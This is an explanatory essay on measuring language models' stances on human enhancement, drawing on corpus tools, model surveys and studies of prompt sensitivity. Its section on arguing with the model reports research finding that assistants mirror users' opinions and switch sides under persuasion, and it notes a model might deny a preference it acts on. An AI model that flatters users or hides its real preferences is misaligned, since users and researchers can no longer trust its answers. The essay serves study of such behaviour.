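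### How to count the sides

Researchers could measure the balance in an open corpus by finding documents about enhancement and labelling a sample of them. Three tools would help.

Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, counts how often any phrase appears in a corpus. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "designer babies" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program only has to find the first and last to count them. This takes a fraction of a second even with trillions of tokens, and the program can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase.

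WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") is a set of tools for searching corpora and counting features such as web domains and duplicate documents. Yanai Elazar and colleagues built it and found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a large corpus, were duplicates. Duplication matters for a controversial subject because hundreds of websites may carry the same news agency story about gene-edited babies.

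OLMoTrace starts with an answer from an OLMo model and finds long stretches of it that appear word for word in the model's training text. If the model wrote that death gives life meaning, a researcher could see whether it had repeated someone's sentence. But a match would not prove that the model got the idea from that document, and an argument the model had reworded might have no match.

A stance count would then go roughly as follows:

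1. Choose search phrases that both sides use, and check how many relevant documents they miss.
2. Retrieve the matching documents and record which ones are copies.
3. Draw a random sample, and have at least two people independently label each document as critical, favourable, balanced or irrelevant.
4. Calculate the share on each side and the margin of error.
5. Work out how much of each kind of text the model read during training.

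The choice of search terms in the first step could decide the result. Critics use the phrase "designer babies" especially often, while "morphological freedom", meaning the right to change one's own body, is used mainly by transhumanists. A search for either phrase alone would find too many documents from one side. The labellers would also need a separate category for each technology, since an author might welcome a longer life but oppose brain chips.

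Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a search finds a million documents that mention human enhancement, and researchers label a random sample of 1,000. They find that 600 take no side, perhaps because they are course lists or neutral encyclopedia entries. Of the other 400, 240 are critical and 160 are favourable, so 60% of the documents that take a side are critical. The usual 95% margin of error is

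1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 0.048,

or about 5 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 55% and 65%. To halve the margin, the researchers would need four times as many documents.

The margin covers only sampling error, and labelling errors could be much larger. Suppose the labellers marked one in five favourable documents as critical because those documents quoted opponents at length, and made no other mistakes. If the true critical share were 50%, they would record 50% + (0.2 × 50%), which is 60%. The critical majority in the example would then come entirely from misreading papers like Bostrom's fable.

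### Mentions, stances and training weight

The number of mentions shows how much people write about enhancement, and the labels show which side they take. Neither shows how much critical or favourable text the model was trained on, because documents differ in length and developers can repeat some of them during training.

Suppose the critical documents in the invented sample are mostly news stories averaging 800 words, and the favourable ones are mostly essays averaging 3,000 words. Suppose also that the developer considers the essays high-quality and includes them twice.

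| | Critical | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 240 | 160 |
| Average length in words | 800 | 3,000 |
| Times the model reads each one | 1 | 2 |
| Total words read | 192,000 | 960,000 |

Critics wrote 60% of the documents, but five sixths of the words the model is trained on come from supporters. Under different assumptions, the weighting could favour the critics instead.

Documents in real corpora differ in length by at least this much. In the Pile, the average philosophy paper is about 17 times as long as the average web page. Since the recommended mixture also repeats the papers, the average paper supplies about 34 times as much training text as the average page, though a count of documents would treat them as equal.

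Even the number of words is only an estimate of how much a text influences a model. A model may learn more from a clear answer to a direct question than from a passage of the same length in a novel. Only experiments can show how far a given amount of text shifts the model's answers.

The result also depends on which opinions the documents are compared with. Suppose again that 60% of the documents that take a side are critical. In the 2021 survey, Americans who had an opinion on editing babies' genes to protect them from disease divided evenly, so the text would be more critical than the public. But 56% called brain chips a bad idea and 13% a good one, so about 81% of those with an opinion were critical, and the same text would be less critical than the public. Researchers would have to compare documents about each technology with opinions about that technology.

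Until someone does this, any answer is a guess. The training text is probably more favourable than the public towards raising intelligence and linking brains to computers, because philosophers and futurists write so much of the serious discussion and most people dislike both ideas. It could easily be more critical than the public of editing embryos to prevent disease, because so much of the writing followed He Jiankui's experiment, while the public is divided or, in much of Europe, supportive. The Pile and C4 were complete before many of the startups now promoting embryo editing existed, so newer models may have been trained on a different mixture.

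## What do language models say when asked about enhancement?

Several people have asked language models for their views, but most asked about philosophical or moral views in general and raised enhancement only in passing, if at all. Most of these tests are small, and some are informal polls that a company or a hobbyist put online.

When someone asks a model about enhancement, it may report what other people think, predict what a particular person would say, or give its own verdict. Only its own verdict is direct evidence of whether it leans transhumanist or bioconservative. A model can accurately describe Kass's case against immortality without favouring it.

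### Gene editing and the early chatbots

In early studies, language models gave few verdicts on gene editing. When researchers asked ChatGPT about CRISPR, it described the views of various stakeholders but gave no opinion of its own. Another study compared ChatGPT with Bard, then Google's chatbot, and varied the political affiliation and region in the prompts. This design can show whether a model adjusts its answer to the person in the prompt, but it reveals less about what the model would answer if the prompt didn't mention politics. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

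A reply that only reports stakeholders' views can still favour one side, because the model has to choose whose views to include. For example, an answer about embryo editing that describes the hopes of three geneticists will leave a different impression from one that describes the views of a geneticist, a disability campaigner and a bishop.

### Immortality

The PhilPapers Survey of philosophers includes a question on whether they would choose immortality. Early in 2026, an independent tester gave the survey to several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Grok 3. Each model answered five times at its default temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary between runs. GPT-4o and Grok 3 gave the least favorable answers on immortality, and GPT-4o rejected it in four of five runs.

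With only five runs, GPT-4o would have about a 19% chance (6 in 32) of rejecting immortality at least four times even if it had no preference and answered at random. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate of rejection runs from 28% to 99%. The result therefore weakly suggests that GPT-4o leaned against immortality under this prompt, but it is not enough to tell whether the model was more opposed than philosophers, 41% of whom said no.

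It is also unclear whom the question is about when a model answers it. A philosopher who answers is thinking about their own death, but a model might answer as an AI system, which does not age, or as an imaginary human, and it might switch between the two from one run to the next. "Immortality" is ambiguous too, since it could mean a life that can never end or one that people can end when they like. Williams's argument about boredom has much less force against the second.

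Opper, an AI software company, posted a vote among language models on whether immortality would be wonderful, using a Japanese phrase that means never ageing and never dying. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, voted no. It argued that life gets much of its meaning from being finite, and that without death people would feel no urgency to achieve things or to love deeply. It also cited the psychological burden of outliving others. Another model was more favourable, and said that immortality would let people explore existence, creativity and human connection, provided they managed its ethical, social and environmental effects responsibly.

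Claude Opus 4's main reason closely resembles Kass's claim that knowing time is short makes people serious. It is a bioconservative reason, because it would still apply if immortality were safe and free for everyone. The point about outliving others is weaker, since it holds only if most people go on dying. A transhumanist could accept the conditions that the favourable model attached.

One reply from each model is not enough to establish whether either leans transhumanist or bioconservative. The question also goes further than most proposals for life extension, so someone could reject a life that never ends and still welcome one of 200 years.

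In a separate exercise called the AI Roundtable, Opper asked six models whether, after gaining "full intelligence", they would acquire a human body and live a finite human life or remain digital until civilisation collapsed. All six (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro) chose the human life, for the sake of physical reality and emotional depth.

The models' unanimous choice of the human life doesn't show that they oppose living indefinitely, because the two options differed in more than length. A model could have chosen the human life because it valued having a body, even though that life was short. To separate the two considerations, Opper could also have offered a human body that lasted as long as civilisation and a digital existence of eighty years. If the models preferred the long-lasting body to the ordinary one, their answers would support radical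 life extension.

The models had also read one another's answers, so their six answers were not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each model had a 70% chance of choosing the human life on its own. If they answered independently, all six would choose it only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). If every model in a minority then switched to the majority's answer, all six would end up choosing the human life whenever at least four had started with it, or about 74% of the time.

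Another problem with asking a machine whether it would like to be human is that many stories have nonhuman characters who want to be. Pinocchio wants to be a real boy, and in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* an angel gives up eternity to live as a man. A model may just be continuing such a story, and we would then learn little from its answer about whether it thinks people should live longer.

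In the PhilPapers test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 showed more interest in immortality than GPT-4o and Grok 3 did. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, close successors to the first two, turned down an indefinite digital existence in Opper's exercise. The newer versions may have different tendencies, but the difference between the questions could explain the results by itself, since a person could sensibly want to live for centuries without wanting to spend them inside a computer.

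### Do models' other philosophical views predict their answers?

In January 2025, another informal test put the 40 main questions of the PhilPapers Survey to five models. The prompt asked how they would answer if they had opinions. These questions leave out genetic engineering, immortality and mind uploading, but some of the answers bear on arguments about enhancement. All five models, including DeepSeek-R1, held that the mind is physical. The other four gave these answers:

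| Question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | Atheism | Agnostic atheism | Atheism | Atheism |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychology | Psychology | Psychology | Psychology |
| Would a person survive a teletransporter? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is life's meaning subjective or objective? | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective |
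| Would you enter a machine that simulates a pleasant life? | No | No | No | No |
| Should people eat animal products? | No | Yes, but not meat | Yes, with ethical limits | Yes |

Some bioconservative arguments depend on premises that these models rejected, such as the existence of God. And if people create the meaning of their own lives, it is not obvious why they couldn't keep doing so past ninety. Yet Claude Opus 4, a later model in the same family as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told Opper that much of life's meaning comes from the fact that it ends. So a model's answers about philosophy in general do not reliably predict its answers about enhancement.

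A model's answers can also conflict. GPT-4o answered that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. It also answered that a teletransporter, which in the thought experiment destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy somewhere else, would kill that person, even though the copy would have all their memories and character. A model with both views might welcome mind uploading in reply to one question and call it death in reply to another.

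The newer models in the 2026 test accepted that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness more often than philosophers do (90% to 62%). This is the puzzle of why physical processes in the brain produce any experience at all. Accepting that the problem exists gives people a reason to doubt whether a copy of a mind running on a computer would experience anything, and so to be cautious about uploading, even if they think the mind is physical.

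The 2026 test also included two trolley dilemmas. In every run, every model would divert a runaway trolley from five people to a track where it would kill one. None would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. (GPT-4o had answered "push" in the 2025 test, so even this result may depend on the prompt or the model version.) The models apparently did not judge actions by their consequences alone. The reversal test concerns only consequences, so a model could accept that a more intelligent population would be better off and still agree with Habermas that parents should not design a child.

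David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, has also given the PhilPapers Survey to various models. According to Northeastern's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that they often agree with each other on questions that divide philosophers. This was surprising, since companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks. The models favoured vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat, and their answers tended to fit what Freeborn calls the "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist" clusters of beliefs. Rationalists in this sense try to adjust their beliefs to the evidence by the rules of probability, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

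Many supporters of enhancement belong to the rationalist community, but a model could treat probability and animal suffering as rationalists do without being a transhumanist or sharing their hopes for more intelligent children. Freeborn suggests that training data and system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives a model, may explain the models' answers. He is wary of calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their position under pressure.

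Most people eat meat, so models that favour giving it up are not simply defending what people already do. If the same models were cautious about enhancement, a general attachment to the status quo would not be enough to explain their caution.

A newer test supports Freeborn's remark about effective altruism. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) reports the answers that seven models gave on 9 May 2026 to two questions, one about giving money and the other about the morally best jobs. Some models were run with several settings, making ten configurations in all. The prompts acknowledged that people disagree but told the models to pick an answer. The replies were close to what effective altruists recommend, and this seemed to hold when the wording varied slightly. The test used a private browsing mode so that the models would not recognise the person asking, but they could still have responded to a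 location in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the movement is strong.

Effective altruism's best-known causes are global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes, and someone can support all of these without having a view on enhancement. An effective altruist might oppose spending money on embryo editing, since one IVF cycle in America costs as much as a few thousand mosquito nets.

Models also lean secular in surveys of values beyond philosophy. The investor Tomasz Tunguz describes a test in which *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that has mapped moral beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981. One of its scales runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasize collective basic needs, to individual self-expression. Most of the models were secular and individualist, far from the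 populations of most countries, but they were also far apart from one another. This is compatible with Freeborn's finding that models agree, because they could all be more secular than most people and still differ a good deal.

Among Americans, the least religious were about three times as likely as the most religious to say that editing babies' genes to prevent disease would be good for society. If the same link held for models, their secular answers would suggest that they favour gene editing. But models may lack whatever produces the link in people, such as trust in scientists or distance from a church that condemns the practice.

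### Can a model speak for philosophers?

Someone who wants to know what experts think about enhancement might ask a model to answer as an expert would. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how well models do this. They gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms, where they took their doctorates and when they graduated. They then asked each model to answer the PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would.

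Shi and Haupt scored the answers on a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", and calculated how much the answers to each question varied. The average variance was 0.062 for the real philosophers, 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's imitations of them and 0.026 for GPT-5.1's. By this measure, the philosophers' answers varied between 1.4 and 2.4 times as much as the models'.

Variance can fall because more people take the same side, but also because their answers become milder. If half of a group accepts a view (scored 1) and the other half rejects it (scored 0), the variance is 0.25. If they only leaned towards or against the view, scoring 0.75 and 0.25, the variance would be 0.0625, a quarter as much, although nobody would have changed sides.

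Milder answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shi and Haupt found other signs that the models exaggerated agreement. The models linked answers to different questions more tightly than philosophers do, and they treated specialists in a field as if they held very similar views. Fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on philosophers' actual positions didn't solve the problem. The model reproduced the links between questions better, but the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028.

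If the same thing happens with enhancement, a model asked to answer as a philosopher could make philosophers seem nearly unanimous that human genetic engineering is permissible, even though about a fifth of them call it impermissible or lean that way. This would mean that the model imitates philosophers inaccurately, but it would not show how the model answers without an assigned role.

### Accepting therapy and hedging on enhancement

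None of these tests establishes that language models treat therapy and enhancement differently, because none put matching questions about both to the same models. The conditional answer in Opper's vote is about immortality, and the vote had no question about treating disease to compare it with. A cautious assistant might still be expected to approve of gene editing that prevents a disease and become non-committal when the same technique would give a healthy child a better memory. Most Americans draw a similar line, and human raters who prefer careful replies could reinforce it.

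A proper test would use pairs of questions that differ only in the purpose of the intervention. One question might describe an edit that prevents dementia, and the other an edit that gives a healthy person a better memory than anyone has ever had. In both, the edit would be safe, free and voluntary.

If models did accept therapy and hedge on enhancement, they might be taking a middle position, as the American academies did in 2017. A model with such a position should be able to state its rule and apply it consistently to hard cases, such as an edit that makes healthy children resistant to Ebola and a drug that prevents heart disease by slowing ageing. If the model approved of the edit for preventing disease but rejected the drug for extending life, it would need another principle to explain the difference.

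The hedging might instead be a refusal to answer. Developers often train models not to take sides on controversial subjects, and the early ChatGPT replies about CRISPR look like a result of that training. We can check this by comparing how the same model handles other disputes. In the philosophical surveys, models chose an answer about eating meat or diverting a trolley when the format called for one. If a model answered a question about eating meat but declined to answer one about memory enhancement in the same format, it would be treating enhancement as a special case.

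Or the hedging might be mild bioconservatism. To distinguish this from a refusal, researchers would have to record separately how often a model gives a verdict and which verdict it gives. Here are invented results for two models that each answer 100 questions about treatments and 100 about enhancements.

| | Treatments (both models) | Enhancements (model A) | Enhancements (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
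| Favourable | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Unfavourable | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| No verdict | 10 | 70 | 70 |

Both models usually give no verdict on enhancements. When model A does give one, it is favorable about as often as unfavorable, so its hedging is mostly a refusal to answer. Model B's verdicts are unfavorable five times as often as favorable, which would be a bioconservative lean. Reporting only the rates of favorable verdicts, 15% for model A and 5% for model B, would make both models look opposed to enhancement.

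The reasons in a reply matter as well as the verdict. Either a transhumanist or a bioconservative could warn about chromosome damage or unequal access, but the objection that enhancement would make children into products or drain life of meaning is bioconservative. If the question stipulates that the edit is safe and free, and the reply still focuses on safety and cost, the model may be repeating the caution common in its training text on the subject instead of evaluating the case described.

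Even a refusal can influence what a user believes. Suppose a model endorses without reservation an edit that prevents disease, but always adds a warning about human dignity when the edit would improve memory. A parent who asked about both would probably conclude that the difference between therapy and enhancement matters morally, a claim that Savulescu, for one, would reject.

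## Do those answers survive rewording, argument and forced choices?

GPT-4o chose to push the man off the footbridge in one informal test and refused in another. Its answers about immortality or edited embryos may change just as easily.

A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, so any reply is one of many it could have given. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the most likely word every time, which removes most of the randomness. But the most likely word depends on the whole prompt, so a small change in wording can still change the answer.

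One answer is only weak evidence of a lean. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model with a transhumanist lean would say yes 70% of the time when asked whether it would be good for people to live to 200, and a model with no lean would say yes half the time. A yes is then 1.4 times as likely from the model with the lean, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should become only 58% confident of the lean. Seventy yeses in a hundred would favour it by more than 3,000 to one, but only if the answers were independent and came from many different wordings. A hundred answers to the same sentence would mostly show how the model reacts to that sentence.

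### Changing the format or the task

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the cultural values that models express in surveys depend on the survey's format. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 questions that pollsters had put to people in 15 countries. Without changing what the questions meant, they reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of its answer.

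The standard deviation between the countries' answers was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's answers resembled one country's rather than another's because of the order of the options. The temperature was zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the changes.

The same researchers also tried a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote each job applicant's cover letter in two opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated which version they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted several preferences considerably. So did telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager, although both should want similar things from a letter. Preferences about hierarchy hardly moved in either case. Some of a model's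 preferences are evidently steadier than others, and we can't assume that its preferences about enhancement are steady.

Generalising from one kind of enhancement to another would also be risky. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, in both the human data and the models' answers. Americans also judged enhancements differently, dividing evenly over editing embryos to prevent disease but mostly disliking brain chips. A model's answers could similarly favour longer lives but oppose embryo editing and brain chips.

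The task a model is given can matter as much as the format of the question. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave four models the profiles of 100 imaginary American voters. The models either predicted how each person would vote on a policy or estimated how a yes or a no would affect that person's welfare over time, and the researchers calculated a vote from those estimates. On average, the models predicted that 59% of the voters would support more immigration. When long-term welfare was given the most weight in the second task, support rose to 92%, closer to the models' own position.

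Immigration was one of 15 topics on which experts have no settled view. Across them, the share of votes that matched the model's own position rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Fulay and colleagues did not ask about enhancement, but a similar shift could occur there. A doctor who asked a model whether a patient would want an anti-ageing drug would be asking for a prediction. If she asked whether the drug would be good for the patient in the long run, the answer might depend more on the model's own position, even though the question still seemed to be about the patient.

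### Choosing between two outcomes

If single answers are unreliable, a researcher can collect thousands of them and look for a pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events. They gave each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The paper's examples include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth, but no case of human enhancement.

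The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results. A model that always picked the first option would therefore come out as indifferent. They then gave each event x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and looked for the numbers that best fitted the choices. On this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%.

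Random answers would not fit such a scale well, because they would often be circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. With three events, there are eight ways to choose between the three pairs, and two of them are circular, so coin flips would produce a circle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The larger models also tended to stick to their rankings when they answered in their own words. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

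This is the best evidence that models' preferences are more than noise. A similar test could compare events such as "people commonly live to 150 in good health" with many others. These comparisons are needed because the probability in the formula depends on the gap between two values relative to their spread. Suppose a model values a long life at 0.2 and an ordinary one at 0, with a spread of 0.1 for each. It would choose the long life about 92% of the time, and just as often if the gap and the spreads were all ten times as large. To find out whether the model values longer lives highly, a researcher would have to see whether it also preferred them to, say, the 10% fall in poverty.

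Forced choices can also produce preferences that disappear when the model is given a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which became the study's most widely reported result. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The model again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

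Khan and colleagues conclude that answers of this kind are largely products of how researchers ask for them, which may go too far. A model that claims to have no preference but consistently picks the same option when forced to choose has at least a slight preference, or a habit. GPT-4o may also have learned in training to call all lives equal, which would explain its middle answers without showing what it does when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated something like this, remarking that the model might deny the preference if asked outright. The two teams also measured different things, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. Still, the experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that a ranking from forced choices can look like a strong conviction even when the model would not rank the options if given the choice.

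Researchers testing models' views on enhancement should ask questions both with and without a middle option. A model that always chose the middle option when offered one, and favoured longer lives only when it wasn't, would have at most a weak transhumanist lean. Favouring longer lives even when a middle option was available would be much stronger evidence of a transhumanist lean.

### Arguing with the model

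People who care about enhancement are more likely to argue with a chatbot than to give it a questionnaire. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) compared asking an assistant for its opinion with arguing with it. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, played a user who was undecided, in favour or against. In some conversations the user asked for the assistant's opinion more and more insistently over five turns. In others the user argued a case and never asked for an opinion. A third model judged which side the assistant's last reply supported.

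The researchers tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, none of which concerns human enhancement. The closest topics are euthanasia, abortion, animal experiments and whether AI systems can be conscious.

An assistant mirrored the user if it ended up agreeing with both the user in favour and the user against. The median assistant did this on 50% of the topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.6, although the paper's abstract describes it as two- to threefold. Assistants differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick went from 34% to 95% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 5% to 8%, while Kimi K2 mirrored the user less often in arguments than when asked for its opinion.

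Nearly all the larger assistants mirrored the user's view on euthanasia, even when the user asked for the assistant's own opinion. This result is the most relevant to enhancement, since both subjects involve medicine, death and control over one's own body. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at first supported the claim that AI can be conscious, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 opposed it, but none of the four kept the same pattern of answers when the user argued.

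Changing one's mind in response to an argument is often good, and someone new to a subject might reasonably be persuaded after hearing only one side. Each simulated user gave the assistant only one side of the argument about euthanasia, but the assistants had almost certainly trained on both sides already. If the same assistant agrees with a supporter in one conversation and an opponent in the next, the user's position explains its answer better than the arguments do.

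If assistants behave the same way about enhancement, a follower of Kass and a transhumanist could each argue with one about ageing and come away thinking it agreed with them. We would learn very little about the model from screenshots of such conversations. An assistant might not even keep a position it already held. Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which an assistant had sided one way with an undecided user and had Claude Opus 4.6 argue the opposite. The assistant changed sides in 71% of them, and in 59% when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did the arguing. Three assistants changed sides in only 6% to 27% of their cases.

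In a sample of the conversations, when an undecided user kept asking directly, the assistants had taken a side by the fourth turn about 96% of the time. A test with only one turn could therefore exaggerate how neutral a model is, because a model that gives no verdict on memory enhancement in its first reply might give one if the user asks three more times.

The results for any one assistant and topic are much less certain than the averages. When 148 conversations were repeated with the same settings, the judge gave the same verdict 79% of the time. Deciding whether an assistant mirrors the user takes three conversations. If the verdicts vary independently, all three would match the first three in a repeat only about half the time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

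An opinion that a model would abandon under argument can still affect people. Many users ask a question once, read the reply and leave, so the model's first answer matters more for them than the one it might have reached after five rounds of argument.

### Acting and leaving things alone

A model could also discourage enhancement because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, without having any view about human nature. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested for this bias in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025) by giving 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas where acting would do more good overall but break a moral rule, the models favoured doing nothing more often than the people did.

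A second experiment confirmed this and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant. They advised against doing something when asked whether to do it, but their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant doing it. Both patterns appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

In most decisions about enhancement, using the technology is the action and leaving the body as it is is the omission. A model with a strong omission bias would therefore often advise against enhancement, even if it agreed in general that adults should be free to enhance themselves. Suppose a healthy woman of sixty asks whether she should start a treatment against ageing. Over the next ten years, 3 in 100 people who take it will die from side effects. Of those who don't take it, 5 in 100 will die from diseases it would have prevented.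 If all these deaths count equally, she should take the treatment. But a model that gave deaths caused by the treatment twice the weight would compare 6 with 5 and advise her not to.

Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so this weighting isn't always a mistake. The usual reason is that nobody may impose harm on another person for the sake of a greater good. That reason is weak in this woman's case, because she would bear both risks and could consent to either. It is stronger for an embryo, which can't consent to an edit. A cautious answer about embryos might therefore rest on a defensible principle, but the same caution about an adult's own treatment would be harder to justify.

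Omission bias can also favour the transhumanist side. If everyone already had a treatment that worked until somebody switched it off, a model with this bias would tend to leave it on. All the models in the 2026 philosophical test would divert the runaway trolley, so models do not always prefer inaction. But that dilemma is so famous that they may have learned the usual answer, and a question about an imaginary treatment for ageing has no usual answer to copy.

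### Misjudging how divided people are

A model that gave steady answers of its own could still misreport other people's. When models imitated philosophers, they understated how much the philosophers disagree. Shi and Haupt found that, of the survey's 100 questions, the models were worst at predicting who would choose immortality. Their typical error was 0.485 on the scale from 0 to 1. A person who knew nothing about the philosophers could keep every error to 0.5 or less by always answering 0.5, so the philosophers' profiles gave the models very little help.

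Shi and Haupt give no separate figure for human genetic engineering. They count it as applied ethics, which ranked 12th of 14 subject areas for how well the models predicted the answers. The error in this area varied considerably by model, from 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The method may explain part of the missing disagreement. Suppose a model correctly estimates that about two thirds of philosophers consider genetic engineering permissible but can't predict from a profile which ones do. At temperature zero, it gives the most likely answer for each person, so all 277 imitations would call genetic engineering permissible. Shi and Haupt used temperature zero and left testing other settings to later work.

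The same method could exaggerate differences between groups by presenting a view held by a small majority of specialists as unanimous. In the models' imitations, philosophers of biology were more likely than other philosophers to hold that a person's identity depends on biology, by an average of about 43 percentage points across the four models that showed this pattern. Among real philosophers the gap was 11 points, and there were too few specialists for even that figure to be reliable. A model could similarly portray all bioethicists, or all Catholics, as agreeing about embryo editing.

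Models also underestimate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models' descriptions of national values with survey data. The descriptions clustered near the middle of almost every scale and differed markedly from the survey results. Khan and colleagues had models answer opinion questions as people from particular countries would. Even with the better of two prompt types, the models' answers differed from the human answers about 1.9 times as much as the countries' answers differed from each other.

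A user who asks what people think about living to 150 may therefore hear about a consensus that does not exist. To save money, researchers might also have a model simulate the public's answers and then compare them with the model's own. Errors in the simulation could make the model's opinions appear to lean to one side, or hide a real lean, so researchers need answers from real people for the comparison.

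### Turning the reversal test into a probe

In the reversal test, people who oppose raising a trait must say whether lowering it would be good. If a language model rejected both changes, its answers could reflect either committed bioconservatism or a mere preference for whatever exists. A third question, about a society that starts from a different level of the trait, can help distinguish the two.

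The three questions could be about intelligence. In each, the change is safe, free and voluntary, and affects only the next generation.

1. Raise: people are as intelligent as they are today. Would it be good to make the average person more intelligent than anyone has ever been?
2. Lower: people are as intelligent as they are today. Would it be good to make the average person much less intelligent?
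3. Restore: the people of a distant settlement have always been more intelligent than anyone on Earth. Would it be good to give their next generation ordinary human intelligence instead?

Researchers would write ten versions of each question. Five would ask whether the change would be good, and five whether keeping things as they are would be better, so that a habit of answering "no" could not favour one side. They would then ask each model every version ten times, five with the options in one order and five with the order reversed, giving 100 answers to each question. Here are invented results for four models.

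| | Raise: favours change | Lower: favours change | Restore: favours change | Effect of swapping the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 5% | 10% | 4 points |
| Model B | 10% | 5% | 80% | 6 points |
| Model C | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Model D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90 points |

Model A prefers the higher level of intelligence whatever level people start from, which is a transhumanist lean. Model B prefers the ordinary human level even in a society that has never had it, which is a bioconservative lean. Model C prefers whatever level people already have, as it would if it had status quo bias. It answers the first two questions the same way as model B, so the ordinary reversal test would not have distinguished them.

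Model D favours change 95% of the time when the prompt lists that option first and 5% of the time when it comes second. Its even split overall therefore reflects the order of the options rather than a view on enhancement. A researcher who used only one order would have wrongly concluded that the model supports every change or opposes every change, including the one that makes people less intelligent.

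Model C's answers are not enough to show that it is biased. A model that had learned Cohen's principle of keeping valuable things that already exist would give the same answers. So might a bioconservative model that thought it cruel to take an ability away from the settlers' children. Asking which of two unconnected societies has the better life, with no change to either, would remove both reasons for preferring the present level. If model C then chose the society with ordinary intelligence, it would have a bioconservative lean that the third question had hidden.

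Omission bias, a preference for inaction, could also produce model C's answers, since every change in the three questions requires somebody to act. Researchers could check this by rewriting the first question so that intelligence will rise by itself unless a government prevents it. Omission bias would be the main explanation if support for the rise went from 10% to 75%, and would not be the explanation if support stayed near 10%.

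A model's answer can also depend on the size of the change. It might welcome a small rise in intelligence and reject an enormous one, as Agar does. Such a model would look transhumanist if asked only about the small rise, and questions about only the large one would not show how much enhancement it accepts.

A hundred answers also contain less information than a hundred independent ones would, because answers to the same version of a question tend to resemble each other. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error on model A's 85% would be about 7 points. If answers to the same version had a correlation of 0.5, the hundred would be only as informative as about 18 independent answers, and the margin would be about 16 points. Writing thirty more versions would reduce the margin far more than asking the same ten again.

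Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before they test a model's values, as many psychologists now do with experiments. This probe would need the same precaution, because someone who wanted to prove that a model was transhumanist could try fifty wordings and report only the ten that supported that claim.

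## Does the lean come from pretraining text or from later training?

Nobody appears to have traced a model's answers about enhancement back through its training. Researchers have tried this for political opinions, for the conduct of AI systems and, in one small study, for a preference between biological and synthetic engineering. Their results show how a model can acquire a lean, and they make some explanations of a lean on enhancement more plausible than others.

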